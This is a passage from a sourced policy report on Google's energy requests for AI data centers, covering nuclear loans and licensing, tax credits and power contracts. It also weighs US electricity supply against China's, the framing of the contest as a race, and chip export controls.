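The bill would authorize $3.6 billion, enough for three projects at the maximum amount, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. According to Portuondo (2026), in *Bipartisan duo to introduce federal backstop for nuclear reactors*, Risch was reviving an earlier proposal, this time with a prominent Democrat. PolicyRisk, a tracking service, still listed the bill as introduced at the end of August (*ARC Act of 2026*). The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as the permitting bills.

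### What the Energy Department has lent

The Energy Department has moved faster than Congress because it could already make loans. Its loan office, now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, has more than $289 billion in loan authority and can finance up to 80 percent of the cost of an uprate, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026). An uprate replaces equipment such as turbines so an existing reactor can produce more power.

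The office has financed the restart of three closed plants. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE issues $1.9 billion loan for NextEra's Duane Arnold restart* (2026) lists $1.5 billion for Palisades in Michigan in September 2024, $1 billion for the Crane plant in Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) in November 2025, and $1.9 billion for Duane Arnold in Iowa in September 2026. In October 2026 the office also conditionally committed up to $5 billion for uprates that would add nearly 1.1 GW at Constellation Energy's plants. President Trump had ordered the department to bring about 5 GW of uprates and restarts, and officials had identified projects for 94 percent of that capacity, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026).

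The largest step for new reactors is the US Department of Energy's conditional commitment of $17.5 billion in loans, described in *Department of Energy Announces American Nuclear Supply Chain Loans* (2026). The loans would pay for parts that take a long time to make for ten AP1000 reactors, the Westinghouse design used at Vogtle. Each of the five loans would cover a pair of reactors, and Westinghouse and a partner would first put in $500 million each. The department expects this to save up to three years. Buying in bulk addresses the problem of being the first to build, since five projects would share one production run. But the fixed price applies only to the parts, so labor and on-site work could still run over budget.

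The loans also complicate Google's promise to pay its own way. Google will be the main customer of Duane Arnold, and the Energy Department did not immediately answer questions about how the plant's loan fits with the ratepayer protection pledge, Utility Dive reported. NextEra Energy, the plant's owner, has to repay the loan, but taxpayers carry the risk of a default, and Google's pledge protects them only as electricity customers.

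### Faster licensing

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to modernize its licensing. Porat and colleagues asked the commission to carry out the act by having its staff work through technical questions with developers before they formally apply, so that fewer questions remain for the formal review. They also asked it to set reasonable deadlines for license amendments, which owners of existing plants need for changes such as uprates.

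In May 2025 President Trump went further and ordered the commission to adopt fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a decision on a new reactor and 12 months for a decision on keeping an old one running. In the same order he told it to reconsider its radiation limits, and the following month he dismissed one of its members. Google had not asked for the radiation review or the dismissal in its paper. Critics worry that a less independent regulator will approve weaker safety cases, and an accident at one plant could set back the whole industry.

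Licensing often accounts for less of the wait for a new reactor than people in the debate suggest. Kairos Power, a California company developing a small reactor cooled by molten salt, received construction permits for its Hermes 2 plant in November 2024. It broke ground on April 17, 2026, and expects to start operating the plant by 2030, according to Nuclear News' *Kairos Power breaks ground on first power-producing reactor in Oak Ridge* (2026). That schedule leaves about five years between the permits and the start of operation. A review six months shorter would help, but the plant would still start operating around the end of the decade.

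The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review matters more for an existing plant than for a new one, because the reactor is already built. The commission still has to approve Duane Arnold's restart, and a late decision could delay a plant that is otherwise ready.

### Nuclear fuel

Many advanced reactors need more highly enriched uranium than today's plants use, and Russia was long the only commercial source. Companies won't build enrichment plants without fuel orders, and utilities hesitate to order reactors that may have no fuel. Porat and colleagues, citing a 2022 federal assessment, counted only two American commercial enrichment facilities for such fuels.

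The Nuclear Fuel Security Act requires the Energy Department to increase production, which can break the deadlock if the government acts as an early buyer. Google asked the administration to speed this up and publish benchmarks for progress. In January 2026 the department awarded $2.7 billion over ten years to three enrichment companies, two of them for advanced fuel. Google's request matters little for restarts, uprates or the AP1000, which all use conventional fuel.

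### Geothermal, carbon capture and tax credits

Advanced geothermal developers drill into hot rock and circulate water through it, which could make geothermal power possible in far more places. They can't be sure what a site will yield until they have paid for exploratory wells. Google asked Congress for deadlines on federal leases and drilling permits, and asked the administration for better maps of underground heat. A week before Google's paper appeared, the Interior Department had announced emergency procedures that shorten reviews of energy projects on federal land, including geothermal ones, to 28 days at most.

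A gas plant with carbon capture needs somewhere to store the carbon dioxide. Google wants Congress to give a federal agency authority over carbon dioxide pipeline routes, which states now control. It also wants the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue permits for storage wells faster and to let more states issue their own. The EPA gave Texas that power in November 2025, but federal control over pipeline routes would require a new law.

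The tax credits are worth more to a builder than most of these changes. The 45Q credit pays for each ton of carbon dioxide captured and stored, 45Y pays for each kilowatt-hour of clean electricity, and 48E covers part of the cost of building a clean plant. A separate provision lets a developer that owes little tax sell its credits to a company that owes more. At the usual 48E rate of 30 percent, a $5 billion reactor would earn a $1.5 billion credit, which is more than the ARC Act would pay even after a severe cost overrun.

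Google asked Congress to keep all of these. The budget law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, largely kept them for firm power. Nuclear and geothermal projects can claim the full 45Y or 48E credit if construction begins by the end of 2033, subject to limits on involvement by Chinese and certain other foreign entities. The law also kept 45Q and the option to sell credits. But wind and solar projects that began construction after July 4, 2026, must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify.

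That was a partial defeat for Google, which had described the credits as "technology-neutral" and buys a lot of wind and solar power. Porat and colleagues expected wind and solar projects already waiting for a grid connection to support growth in the near term. Congress therefore kept its support for plants that mostly start operating in the 2030s and cut it for some that could start sooner.

### What Google has agreed to buy

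Google has signed contracts for several kinds of firm power. The largest is an agreement to support uprates at 11 Constellation reactors, which Google's head of data center energy, Peterson Corio (2026), announced in October 2026 in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*. The dates for Duane Arnold come from Stan (2026), *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google*, and the target for Kairos comes from World Nuclear News, *Google, Kairos Power, TVA announce collaboration*.

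| Nuclear project | Capacity | Expected date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duane Arnold restart, Iowa | 615 MW | End of 2028 or early 2029 | Loan closed, NRC approval pending |
| Hermes 2, Tennessee | Up to 50 MW | 2030 | Under construction |
| Constellation uprates in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey | 890 MW | Before the end of 2032 | Contract signed |
| Later Kairos reactors | About 450 MW | By 2035 | Planned |

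Google will buy most of Duane Arnold's output for 25 years. At Hermes 2, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, buys the electricity, while Google buys the "clean energy attributes", the right to count the power as carbon-free, according to Google's *Our first advanced nuclear reactor project with Kairos Power*. The original permits for Hermes 2 covered two reactors producing 35 MW of heat each. That is too little heat to generate the contracted 50 MW of electricity, so the contract is for a larger plant than the NRC first approved.

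Google also has an agreement with Georgia Power for uprates at four reactors. Peterson Corio expects the agreement to bring other customers about $900 million in benefits, but doesn't say how much capacity the uprates will add or when they will be completed.

Google's contracts for other firm sources are smaller. The startup Fervo Energy built a 3.5 MW pilot geothermal plant for Google in Nevada, which began operating in 2023, and Google has since arranged to take 115 MW from a larger Fervo project there. In October 2025 Google agreed to buy most of the output of a planned gas plant of about 400 MW in Illinois, which would start in about 2030 and capture around 90 percent of its carbon dioxide. It has also agreed to buy 200 MW from a fusion plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to open in Virginia in the early 2030s. That opening date is the least certain of these, because no fusion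 plant had sold electricity when Google signed the contract.

Peterson Corio writes that Google has "enabled" over 1.5 GW of nuclear capacity through restarts and uprates. The Duane Arnold restart and the Constellation uprates add up to that figure, and neither has delivered any power yet. Running 90 percent of the time, 1.5 GW would produce about 12 TWh a year, slightly more than the increase in Google's data-center electricity use in 2025.

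The Constellation deal adds power in PJM, where prices have risen most, so it meets one test of whether Google protects other customers from higher prices. It does less well on timing, because Constellation's long-term contracts begin between 2029 and 2032, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*, while Google's data centers are growing now.

### Delivery dates and the arrival of highly capable AI

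Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in April 2025 that AI matching the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030. Some AI company leaders now expect it earlier. Nobody knows the date, but Google's nuclear contracts can be compared with two possible dates, the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

By the end of 2028, Google would have at most the 615 MW from Duane Arnold, and none if the restart slips into early 2029. By the end of 2030, Peterson Corio expects Google's agreements to supply nearly a quarter of the government's 5 GW goal for restarts and uprates, or about 1.25 GW. Hermes 2 would bring the total to about 1.3 GW, around 1 percent of the 118 GW of US data-center capacity in BloombergNEF's base case for 2030. Google's own data centers would use an average of around 12 GW worldwide in 2030 if their electricity use grew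 20 percent a year from 2025, about half the recent rate. These plants could supply about a tenth of that.

New reactors would come online even later. If Congress passed cover for cost overruns in early 2027 and a company applied for a construction permit that summer, an 18-month review would end around the start of 2029. If construction then took five years, as at Hermes 2, the reactor would start in about 2034. Halving the review would only move that to the spring of 2033. S&P Global (2026) says the ten AP1000 reactors could be online in the mid-2030s, an estimate that already includes any time saved by the federal loans.

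Protection against cost overruns, quicker permits for new reactors and a domestic supply of advanced fuel therefore can't add much power before 2030. Google's request for prompt decisions on license amendments is its least ambitious nuclear request but the most likely to matter by then, because it applies to existing reactors. A delay of a few months could determine whether Duane Arnold is running at the end of 2028. The tax credits could also help some geothermal plants and batteries open this decade. Otherwise, meeting demand over the next few years depends on gas, on-site generation, and the requests about existing power lines, flexible demand and grid connections.

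The dates for both the reactors and highly capable AI are uncertain. First-of-a-kind plants usually run late, which would make nuclear power matter even less to the near-term competition. But if highly capable AI takes until 2035 or later, nearly all of this power could arrive first. Even if the AI arrives by 2030, developers will need electricity to run it for large numbers of users, so reactors that open in the 2030s could still affect how widely companies can offer it.

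## How far does Google present the buildout as a race with China?

In its written energy proposals, Google defends its requests for power by pointing to economic growth, jobs and lower electricity bills, and never mentions China. Its executives do talk about China, usually when they discuss exports or regulation, and in 2026 two of them compared how fast China and America build. The bluntest calls to beat China with more electricity came from others, above all the Trump administration and OpenAI.

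Race framing presents AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win. That is a stronger claim than saying America should lead, because a country can lead in AI, as in aircraft or medicine, without there being a final winner and while other countries also do well.

### What Google wrote

Google's most competitive wording is in the advice it sent the White House in March 2025, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Google says that "we are in a global AI competition" whose outcome depends on policy, and warns that America's lead "is not assured". It also says that long-term investment in research has given the country an advantage in "the race for global AI leadership". Google uses the word "dominance" only when quoting President Trump's goal for the plan, and otherwise prefers milder terms such as "lead" and "powerhouse".

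Google mentions China only in a passage about patents. It notes that US patent grants to China grew by more than 30 percent in a year. It asks the patent office to keep a procedure for challenging patents granted by mistake, because foreign owners could use them to hold up American developers.

The two paragraphs on energy contain none of this language. Google connects energy with rivalry in one sentence of the 12-page submission, in the next passage, which covers export controls on advanced chips and other technology. It argues that such controls work best alongside domestic energy and infrastructure development, which would maintain "a durable competitive advantage". China was the main target of those controls, so a reader in Washington would have known which competitor Google meant. In the accompanying post, Google repeated the line about a global competition and again left China out.

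Seven weeks later, Porat and colleagues argued for the energy proposals almost entirely by citing domestic benefits. AI could add trillions of dollars to American output over a decade, speed up science and improve health care and education, they wrote, but the power system is too small and in places too old. They mentioned "a new era of American leadership" once, and used the word "competition" once, to complain that the divided western grid weakens competition in electricity markets. Google's announcement, *Investing in workforce, energy infrastructure and the policies needed*, covers growth, jobs and the shortage of electricians, and does not mention a rival country.

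Google's later documents follow the same pattern. When the company signed the ratepayer pledge in March 2026, Corio wrote that America had to solve its energy problem to "remain the world's innovation leader", then spent the rest of the post on bills, jobs and reliability. On the energy page of its June 2026 white paper, Google defends data centers by pointing to online banking, hospitals and 911 systems. The paper's comparison with Eisenhower's highways is also domestic and makes no national-security argument, although Congress named that network the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways.

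The June paper does use the phrase "a global race" in its discussion of regulation. Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, which AI companies would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Its board would weigh safety and security against "bold innovation and speed to market in a global race". For anyone worried about safety, this is a more important place to find the phrase than the energy page, because here Google is weighing international rivalry against caution.

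| Document | "China" | "Race" or "competition" between nations | "Dominance" | "Leadership" or "leader" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, White House submission, March 2025 | Only on patents | Yes, but not in the energy passage | Once, quoting Trump's goal | Yes, but not in the energy passage |
| Porat and colleagues, energy paper, 2025 | No | No | No | Once |
| Corio, ratepayer pledge, March 2026 | No | No | No | Once |
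| Google, AI governance paper, June 2026 | No | Once, about the FARO | No | Yes, but not on the energy page |

Word counts can mislead because Google wrote its energy proposals partly for state legislatures and utility regulators, who have to answer for electricity bills and have little use for an argument about China. A better test is how much Google's case depends on rivalry. Porat and colleagues refer to American leadership once, and their argument for all fifteen proposals would be just as strong without that reference.

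### What its executives use China for

Google's executives are less restrained. On January 29, 2025, two days after the Chinese developer DeepSeek caused American technology shares to fall sharply, Kent Walker wrote in Google's *AI and the future of national security* that America "holds the lead in the AI race" but that the advantage might not last. He asked for government support to help American firms "outcompete China and its national champions" in building data centers. Google's *AI and security* (2025), a collection of posts released that day, opens with a similar claim about the race.

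Walker's post links data centers to China more clearly than anything else Google published in this period. But he wanted support in trade and export policy, and did not ask for more American electricity. He was writing about data centers that serve users around the world.

Walker used the strongest language at the Aspen Security Forum on July 18, 2025. According to the transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025), another panelist, the forum's executive director Anja Manuel, raised the subject. She predicted that Chinese language models would match American ones that year, and the moderator asked Walker whether he agreed. "I think it's neck and neck," he replied. He said that a few years earlier Google would have put the United States years ahead, but that the lead was now a matter of months. He also called the contest "a race for geopolitical influence"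 and compared it with Britain's dominance in the age of coal and steel.

As evidence, Walker cited a count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in which China leads in 57 of 64 critical technologies. He had used the same figures in a January 2025 Fox News op-ed, *How Team Trump can make AI stand for American Innovation*, to argue that China's investments were paying off. The institute ranks countries mainly by their share of highly cited research papers, so its count does not directly measure who builds the best AI or sells the most of it.

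Walker's answer at Aspen was to get AI into wider use. He said that the United States often invents a technology and then fails to deploy it well, and that some 200,000 Chinese companies already used AI. He cited a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that spreading a technology through an economy matters as much as inventing it. The panelist who brought up power plants was Manuel, who said the administration was making them easier to build.

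Porat has estimated a longer American lead than Walker's few months. According to Telecom Live's *Google parent Alphabet CIO Ruth Porat to Donald Trump administration*, she told Bloomberg at Davos that the United States was "probably a year plus ahead in models", though China might be slightly ahead in putting basic AI to use. Both executives see putting AI to use as China's strength, and more electricity for American data centers would help the United States there only indirectly.

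Porat most often brings up China when she talks about foreign customers. In early 2025 she criticized the AI Diffusion Rule, a late Biden administration measure that limited chip exports to many countries, including Switzerland and Israel. According to SIEPR's *Google’s ‘radical rethink’*, an account of her talk at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, she argued that governments want AI for their schools, hospitals and farms, and will find an alternative if Washington blocks them from buying American technology. With China advancing quickly, she said, America could lose its lead. She made the same argument at Davos on January 20, 2026, according to Goswami (2026), in *China could fill AI power vacuum, Google’s Porat warns*, where "power" means influence, not electricity. She said heads of state tell her they would like to work with the United States, but that "if the US is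 not here — we will work with China."

This is a contest for customers. It differs from a race to build the most capable AI first because several suppliers can share a market, and a country that buys Chinese systems this year can buy American ones later. Google has an obvious commercial interest in selling abroad. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, that the government should tighten controls on chips.

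Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, has cited competition with China as a reason for national AI regulation. On November 30, 2025, he told Fox News that more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures, and asked how companies could cope with so many rules and still "compete with countries like China", according to Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*. Google had already asked the White House for a single federal law in March, without mentioning China in that request.

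Google has cited competition with China as a reason to loosen export rules, override state laws and speed up adoption. Because the same argument supports so many different requests, readers can learn little from it about any one of them. Its use suggests that Google regards the competition as real and also finds that citing it persuades policymakers in Washington.

### How electricity came into the argument

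Through most of 2025, Google's executives asked for more power so that America could stay ahead, without naming a rival. In late April, Porat told the Hill & Valley Forum, a Washington meeting of technology executives and policymakers, that the country had underinvested in power and that "to stay ahead, we need to actually address it head-on". At an event in Pennsylvania that July, she thanked Trump for urging investment in AI and energy "so that America can continue to lead". Dembicki's *Google President Praised MAGA Speech Slamming ‘Climate Extremist Agenda’* reports both remarks and criticizes Porat for praising an administration hostile to renewable energy. In her Stanford talk, too, she blamed the state of the grid on two decades of underinvestment, and she mentioned China only when discussing exports.

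Journalists often introduced a rival that Google had not mentioned. Fortune (2025) reported in December on how Google's Thomas Kurian was dealing with the demand for energy, then cited a comparison with China's ability to build data centers by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. That month a Fox interviewer raised the question of whether the United States was equipped to win the AI race on energy. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security, talked mainly about how AI could help energy research, according to Fox Business' *Google executive addresses calls to slow AI, highlights security and energy focus*. Hansen said that if it did, "we, as American innovation, win", but he did not name a rival.

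Marsden Hanna's testimony to Congress in February 2026 went a little further by invoking the AI race, but in Roll Call's account of the hearing, Google and the Republicans argued that a larger energy supply would lower costs. A month later, Porat told an energy conference in Houston that Google was worried the country was "not full throttle on energy", according to Kearney's short report, *US needs more energy development to power AI, Google president says* (2026), which mentions no foreign competitor.

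Pichai expressed concern about how America's building pace compared with China's in an April 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He called this a strategic issue and said, "I really think we need to learn to build things much faster." According to PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI, search, latency and Google's $180bn bet*, he considered power and permits easier problems than the shortage of memory chips, but still saw slow permits as a real limit, even in states that welcome construction, such as Texas and Nevada.

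Porat was more specific at the Economic Club of New York on June 17, 2026. According to *Google CIO Ruth Porat on AI Optimism, Data Centers* (2026), a summary by the website CEOInterviews.AI, she said China had built 80 times as much transmission capacity as the United States over the previous decade and described the gap as a national security matter. She also said that modernizing the grid could free up 100 GW, a figure that appears in the 2025 energy paper, so she had added competition with China to an argument Google was already making.

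Accounts of the talk differed in how much they emphasized this comparison. The website put "the U.S.-China Energy Race" in its title for the talk. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Google’s Ruth Porat takes a rosy view of AI’s impact on communities*, covered the same lunch for Fortune and reported Porat's remarks on jobs, electricity prices and underinvestment, but none on China.

These two remarks are the best evidence that Google presents the buildout itself as a contest with China. They came from its two most senior executives on the subject, who could both have explained a shortage of power lines without mentioning China. But both were speaking in conversation, and in the same month as Porat's talk, Google published a white paper in which it asked for a larger grid without making the comparison with China.

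### Who makes the China argument most openly

The Trump administration's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Its infrastructure chapter says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China's grid has grown rapidly, and that American dominance depends on reversing this trend. Google's energy paper does not make that argument.

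The plan also says coming first matters because the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, quotes this claim. If the claim is right, a country that comes second could lose out even if its own AI is excellent. Google's statements about leadership don't depend on so strong a claim.

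Members of both parties in Congress connect energy with national standing, though not always with China. Before Hanna's hearing, Representative Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, said AI would define "the next era of economic and national security leadership" and could not advance without abundant energy, according to OK Energy Today's *US House committee to explore data center permitting* (2026). At a 2025 hearing, a lawmaker warned that Trump's economic policies could send "America's tech leadership into a tailspin", according to Tech Policy Press' *US Lawmakers Probe AI's Role in Energy and Climate*.

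Congressional committees put the same assumption into the titles of their hearings. One on April 1, 2025, was called "America's AI Moonshot", a reference to the Cold War space race. Josh Levi, testifying there for the Data Center Coalition, opened by calling the topic critical to "America's economy and national security" (*Written Testimony of Josh Levi*, 2025). A hearing eight days later had a title ending in "American Global Competitiveness". David M. Turk, a former deputy energy secretary under President Biden, testified there and urged Congress to use every available tool to power AI data centers quickly and to confront AI's risks as well (*Testimony of David M. Turk*, 2025).

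Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until 2011, testified at that second hearing as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024) had already listed him as the think tank's chair and as Google's former chief executive. He called for more energy of every kind and warned of the consequences if China were first to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Schmidt had left Alphabet's board in 2019, so his testimony shows what Congress was hearing about AI and energy but should not count as a statement by Google.

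Among AI developers, OpenAI has made the argument most directly. In October 2025 it asked the White House for a national effort to add 100 GW of generating capacity a year, and warned of an "electron gap" because China was adding far more power than the United States. Anthropic's July 2025 report *Build AI in America* made a similar comparison and called for at least 50 GW for the American AI industry by 2028. Both companies use China's buildout to help justify the size of their requests. Goswami wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been warning about China for months, and saw some political expediency in such warnings from AI executives.

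### Google's own framing and its audience's

Some of the race language clearly comes from Google's audience. In early 2025 the White House asked companies how to sustain American "dominance", and Google's reply began by welcoming that goal. Lawmakers, moderators and television hosts brought up the race before Google's representatives answered. Walker's op-ed and Pichai's interview, which both named China, appeared on Fox News, whose audience includes much of the administration.

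But OpenAI answered the same White House request on the same day in March 2025 and made the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions central to its case, while Google mentioned China only in a passage on patents. Since both were answering the same request, the difference must come from the companies. Google may have had business reasons for tact, because China's market regulator had opened an antitrust investigation into it the month before, but we don't know whether that affected the wording.

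Google also spoke of a race unprompted. Walker's January 2025 post appeared on the company's own site almost six months before the administration published *Winning the Race*, and in it he noted that he had made the point before. Google itself believes that America leads, could lose its lead and should keep it, and that China is the main competitor for customers abroad.

A race that only one nation can win fits Google's business less well. Pichai told world leaders in New Delhi in 2026 that Google was building an AI hub in Visakhapatnam as part of a $15 billion investment in India (Pichai (2026), in *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*). Lake (2025), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won’t be just one winner*, reported Pichai's view that the AI race would have more than one winner. Google's closest competitors are also American, and a larger American grid would supply them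 too.

Most of the arguments linking electricity to the race with China came from the administration, OpenAI and the press until the spring of 2026, when Pichai and Porat began to make them too. By then, Google had made nearly all its energy requests and had justified them mainly by what more power would do for Americans.

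## Is the United States short of power compared with China, and would that decide the competition?

China can supply electricity to new data centers faster and more cheaply than the United States can, but it runs far less AI because its developers can't get enough advanced chips. American developers lose time waiting for power, but so far the shortage seems to delay them and raise their costs more than it limits how much they can build.

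### How far ahead China is on electricity

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). That is nearly nine times the roughly 63 GW of large new plants and batteries that the US Energy Information Administration had projected for the United States that year. China's total capacity reached 3,890 GW, up 16 percent in a year, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026).

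Capacity overstates what China gained, because 434 GW of the new plants were wind and solar. The average Chinese power plant ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power in 2025, or 36 percent of the year (CGTN, 2026). American solar farms produce about 23 percent of their maximum and wind farms 34 percent, according to the White House's *Achieving Energy Dominance to Power American Prosperity*. At those American rates, China's new wind and solar would average about 114 GW, still five times the average draw of all American data centers in 2024.

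Nuclear power explains little of this gap. China's fleet grew from 31.4 GW in 2016 to 58.7 GW in May 2026, but China added only 1.1 GW of that in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026). The American fleet is still larger, at about 100 GW, but China has more than two dozen reactors under construction. The ten large American reactors that may get federal loans for parts are not expected until the mid-2030s.

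Ruth Porat's claim that China added 80 times as much transmission capacity as the United States over a decade is plausible for long lines between regions, which the United States has hardly built. It would be wrong for the whole grid, since American utilities spend nearly $80 billion a year on transmission and local distribution, by the White House's count. China also needs long lines more, because much of its wind and sun is in the west and most of its people live in the east. It is now moving some data centers west to be near the power, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*.

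China also has more spare capacity when demand peaks. Demand there peaked at about 1,500 GW in the summer of 2025. At the end of that year, the country had about 2,050 GW of capacity excluding wind and solar, 37 percent more than the peak, though some of those plants would always be down for repairs. American grid planners usually aim for a margin of around 15 percent, and some expect to miss it. In 2025 PJM could not buy enough future capacity to cover its projected demand, and the main Texas grid operator forecast a shortfall for the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

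Connection times differ just as much. IEEE ComSoc says that Chinese data centers can go from planning to operation in months, compared with years in the United States, and can pay less than half as much for power. Works in Progress reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for its grid connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023.

The share of new supply that AI would use is what matters for AI. According to the newsletter ruima, the bank Macquarie estimates that AI in China will need, through 2030, only 1 to 5 percent of the power that the country added in the previous five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent in the United States.

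### When more power adds compute

A data center needs chips, electricity and money, and whichever is scarcest limits how much computing it can do. Economists call that input the binding constraint. Stanford course material describes AI supply as a chain in which usable compute grows only as fast as the weakest link.

Suppose a developer needs 2.5 kilowatts and $75,000 for every chip it installs, including the chip's share of the building and cooling. It has ordered 300,000 chips, secured 0.5 GW of power and raised $30 billion. The money would cover 400,000 chips, but the power is enough for only 200,000, so power limits how many it can run. Another 0.25 GW would let the developer run the other 100,000 chips it ordered. Any power beyond that would add nothing until it got more chips.

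The Stanford page rates energy as the current bottleneck because chip production grows by 45 percent a year and energy capacity by only 15 percent. The growth rates alone don't establish this, because data centers used less than 5 percent of American electricity in 2024 and can grow much faster than the total supply if they outbid other customers. Money can also run out before energy does. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* put American capital spending on AI at $400 billion a year in 2025, and argued that the data centers then under construction would have to earn that much over their lifetimes to avoid being a bubble.

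Memory chips can also be the limiting factor, as Sundar Pichai's remarks in April 2026 suggested. If memory limited Google more than power did that spring, an extra gigawatt would have helped little until more memory arrived.

### What one gigawatt is worth to each country

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity in late 2025, and that AI chips use about 40 percent of a site's power. Servers, networking and cooling use most of the rest. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 15 percent.

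| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the chips | 40 percent of a 1 GW site at full load | 400 MW |
| Number of chips | Nvidia B200s, rated at 1 kW each | 400,000 |
| American AI capacity | 75 percent of 30 GW | 22.5 GW |
| Chinese AI capacity | 15 percent of 30 GW | 4.5 GW |
| 1 GW relative to American compute | Equal computing per watt everywhere | 4.4 percent |
| 1 GW relative to Chinese compute | Equal computing per watt everywhere | 22 percent |

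The chip count could be higher. According to the White House, a rack of modern AI chips uses up to 120 kW, and Nvidia's current racks hold 72 chips. If cooling and other overhead add 20 percent to the computing load, a 1 GW site would hold about 500,000 chips. The percentages are even rougher. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 percent a year, so a gigawatt of new chips does more work than a gigawatt of old ones, and the true shares should be larger. But both countries kept building during 2026, which makes the shares smaller. The 75 and 15 percent figures also come from different counts.

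On these assumptions, the same gigawatt would increase China's compute by five times as large a percentage as America's, provided China could fill the site with the same chips, which it can't legally do. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, agreed in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) to consider sales of Nvidia's older H200 to China case by case, but it did not extend that change to more powerful chips such as the B200.

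An H200 draws about 0.7 kW and has roughly 44 percent of a B200's processing power. Matching 400,000 B200s would take about 910,000 H200s and 1.6 GW. China could easily spare the additional 0.6 GW, so abundant electricity partly makes up for its weaker chips, but it would still have to obtain more than twice as many chips. By the table's figures, all the AI data centers in China could run on less than 1 percent of the generating capacity it added in 2025, so more power plants would do little for its AI now.

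### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Chinese developers have been renting American chips in other countries' data centers, even though electricity at home is cheap and plentiful. This is good evidence that they lack chips.

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips that they could not legally buy. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 the department reminded exporters that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a license to receive advanced chips. That guidance concerned chip sales, so a Chinese company could still rent chips from a Malaysian data center that had bought them lawfully.

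The department closed most of that gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 330 B200s, which would draw less than 1 MW at 2.5 kW each, so the rule covers even operations far smaller than the clusters that train leading models. Linked data centers count as one, so operators can't get under the threshold by splitting the work among them. Operators already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get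 a license.

According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Google can therefore keep putting chips in those countries when new electricity supply in the United States is slow to arrive, while its Chinese competitors lose access to chips there. That eases the power constraint on American companies, but it doesn't help policymakers who want the data centers in the United States.

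Early reports suggest that the rule will hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot, one of the leading ones, normally has a major release every six months and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. Both articles appeared within ten days of the rule taking effect, so these are forecasts. Moonshot's also assumes a complete cutoff, which licenses or weak enforcement could prevent. Smuggling is another way around the controls. The April 2026 essay *The Mirror Scarcity*, which pairs America's shortage of power with China's shortage of chips,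 lists two American smuggling cases, worth $160 million and $2.5 billion.

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, says the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. But American developers are trying to stop it, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes pressure on Chinese firms' access to both chips and distillation.

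### Is the American power shortage overstated?

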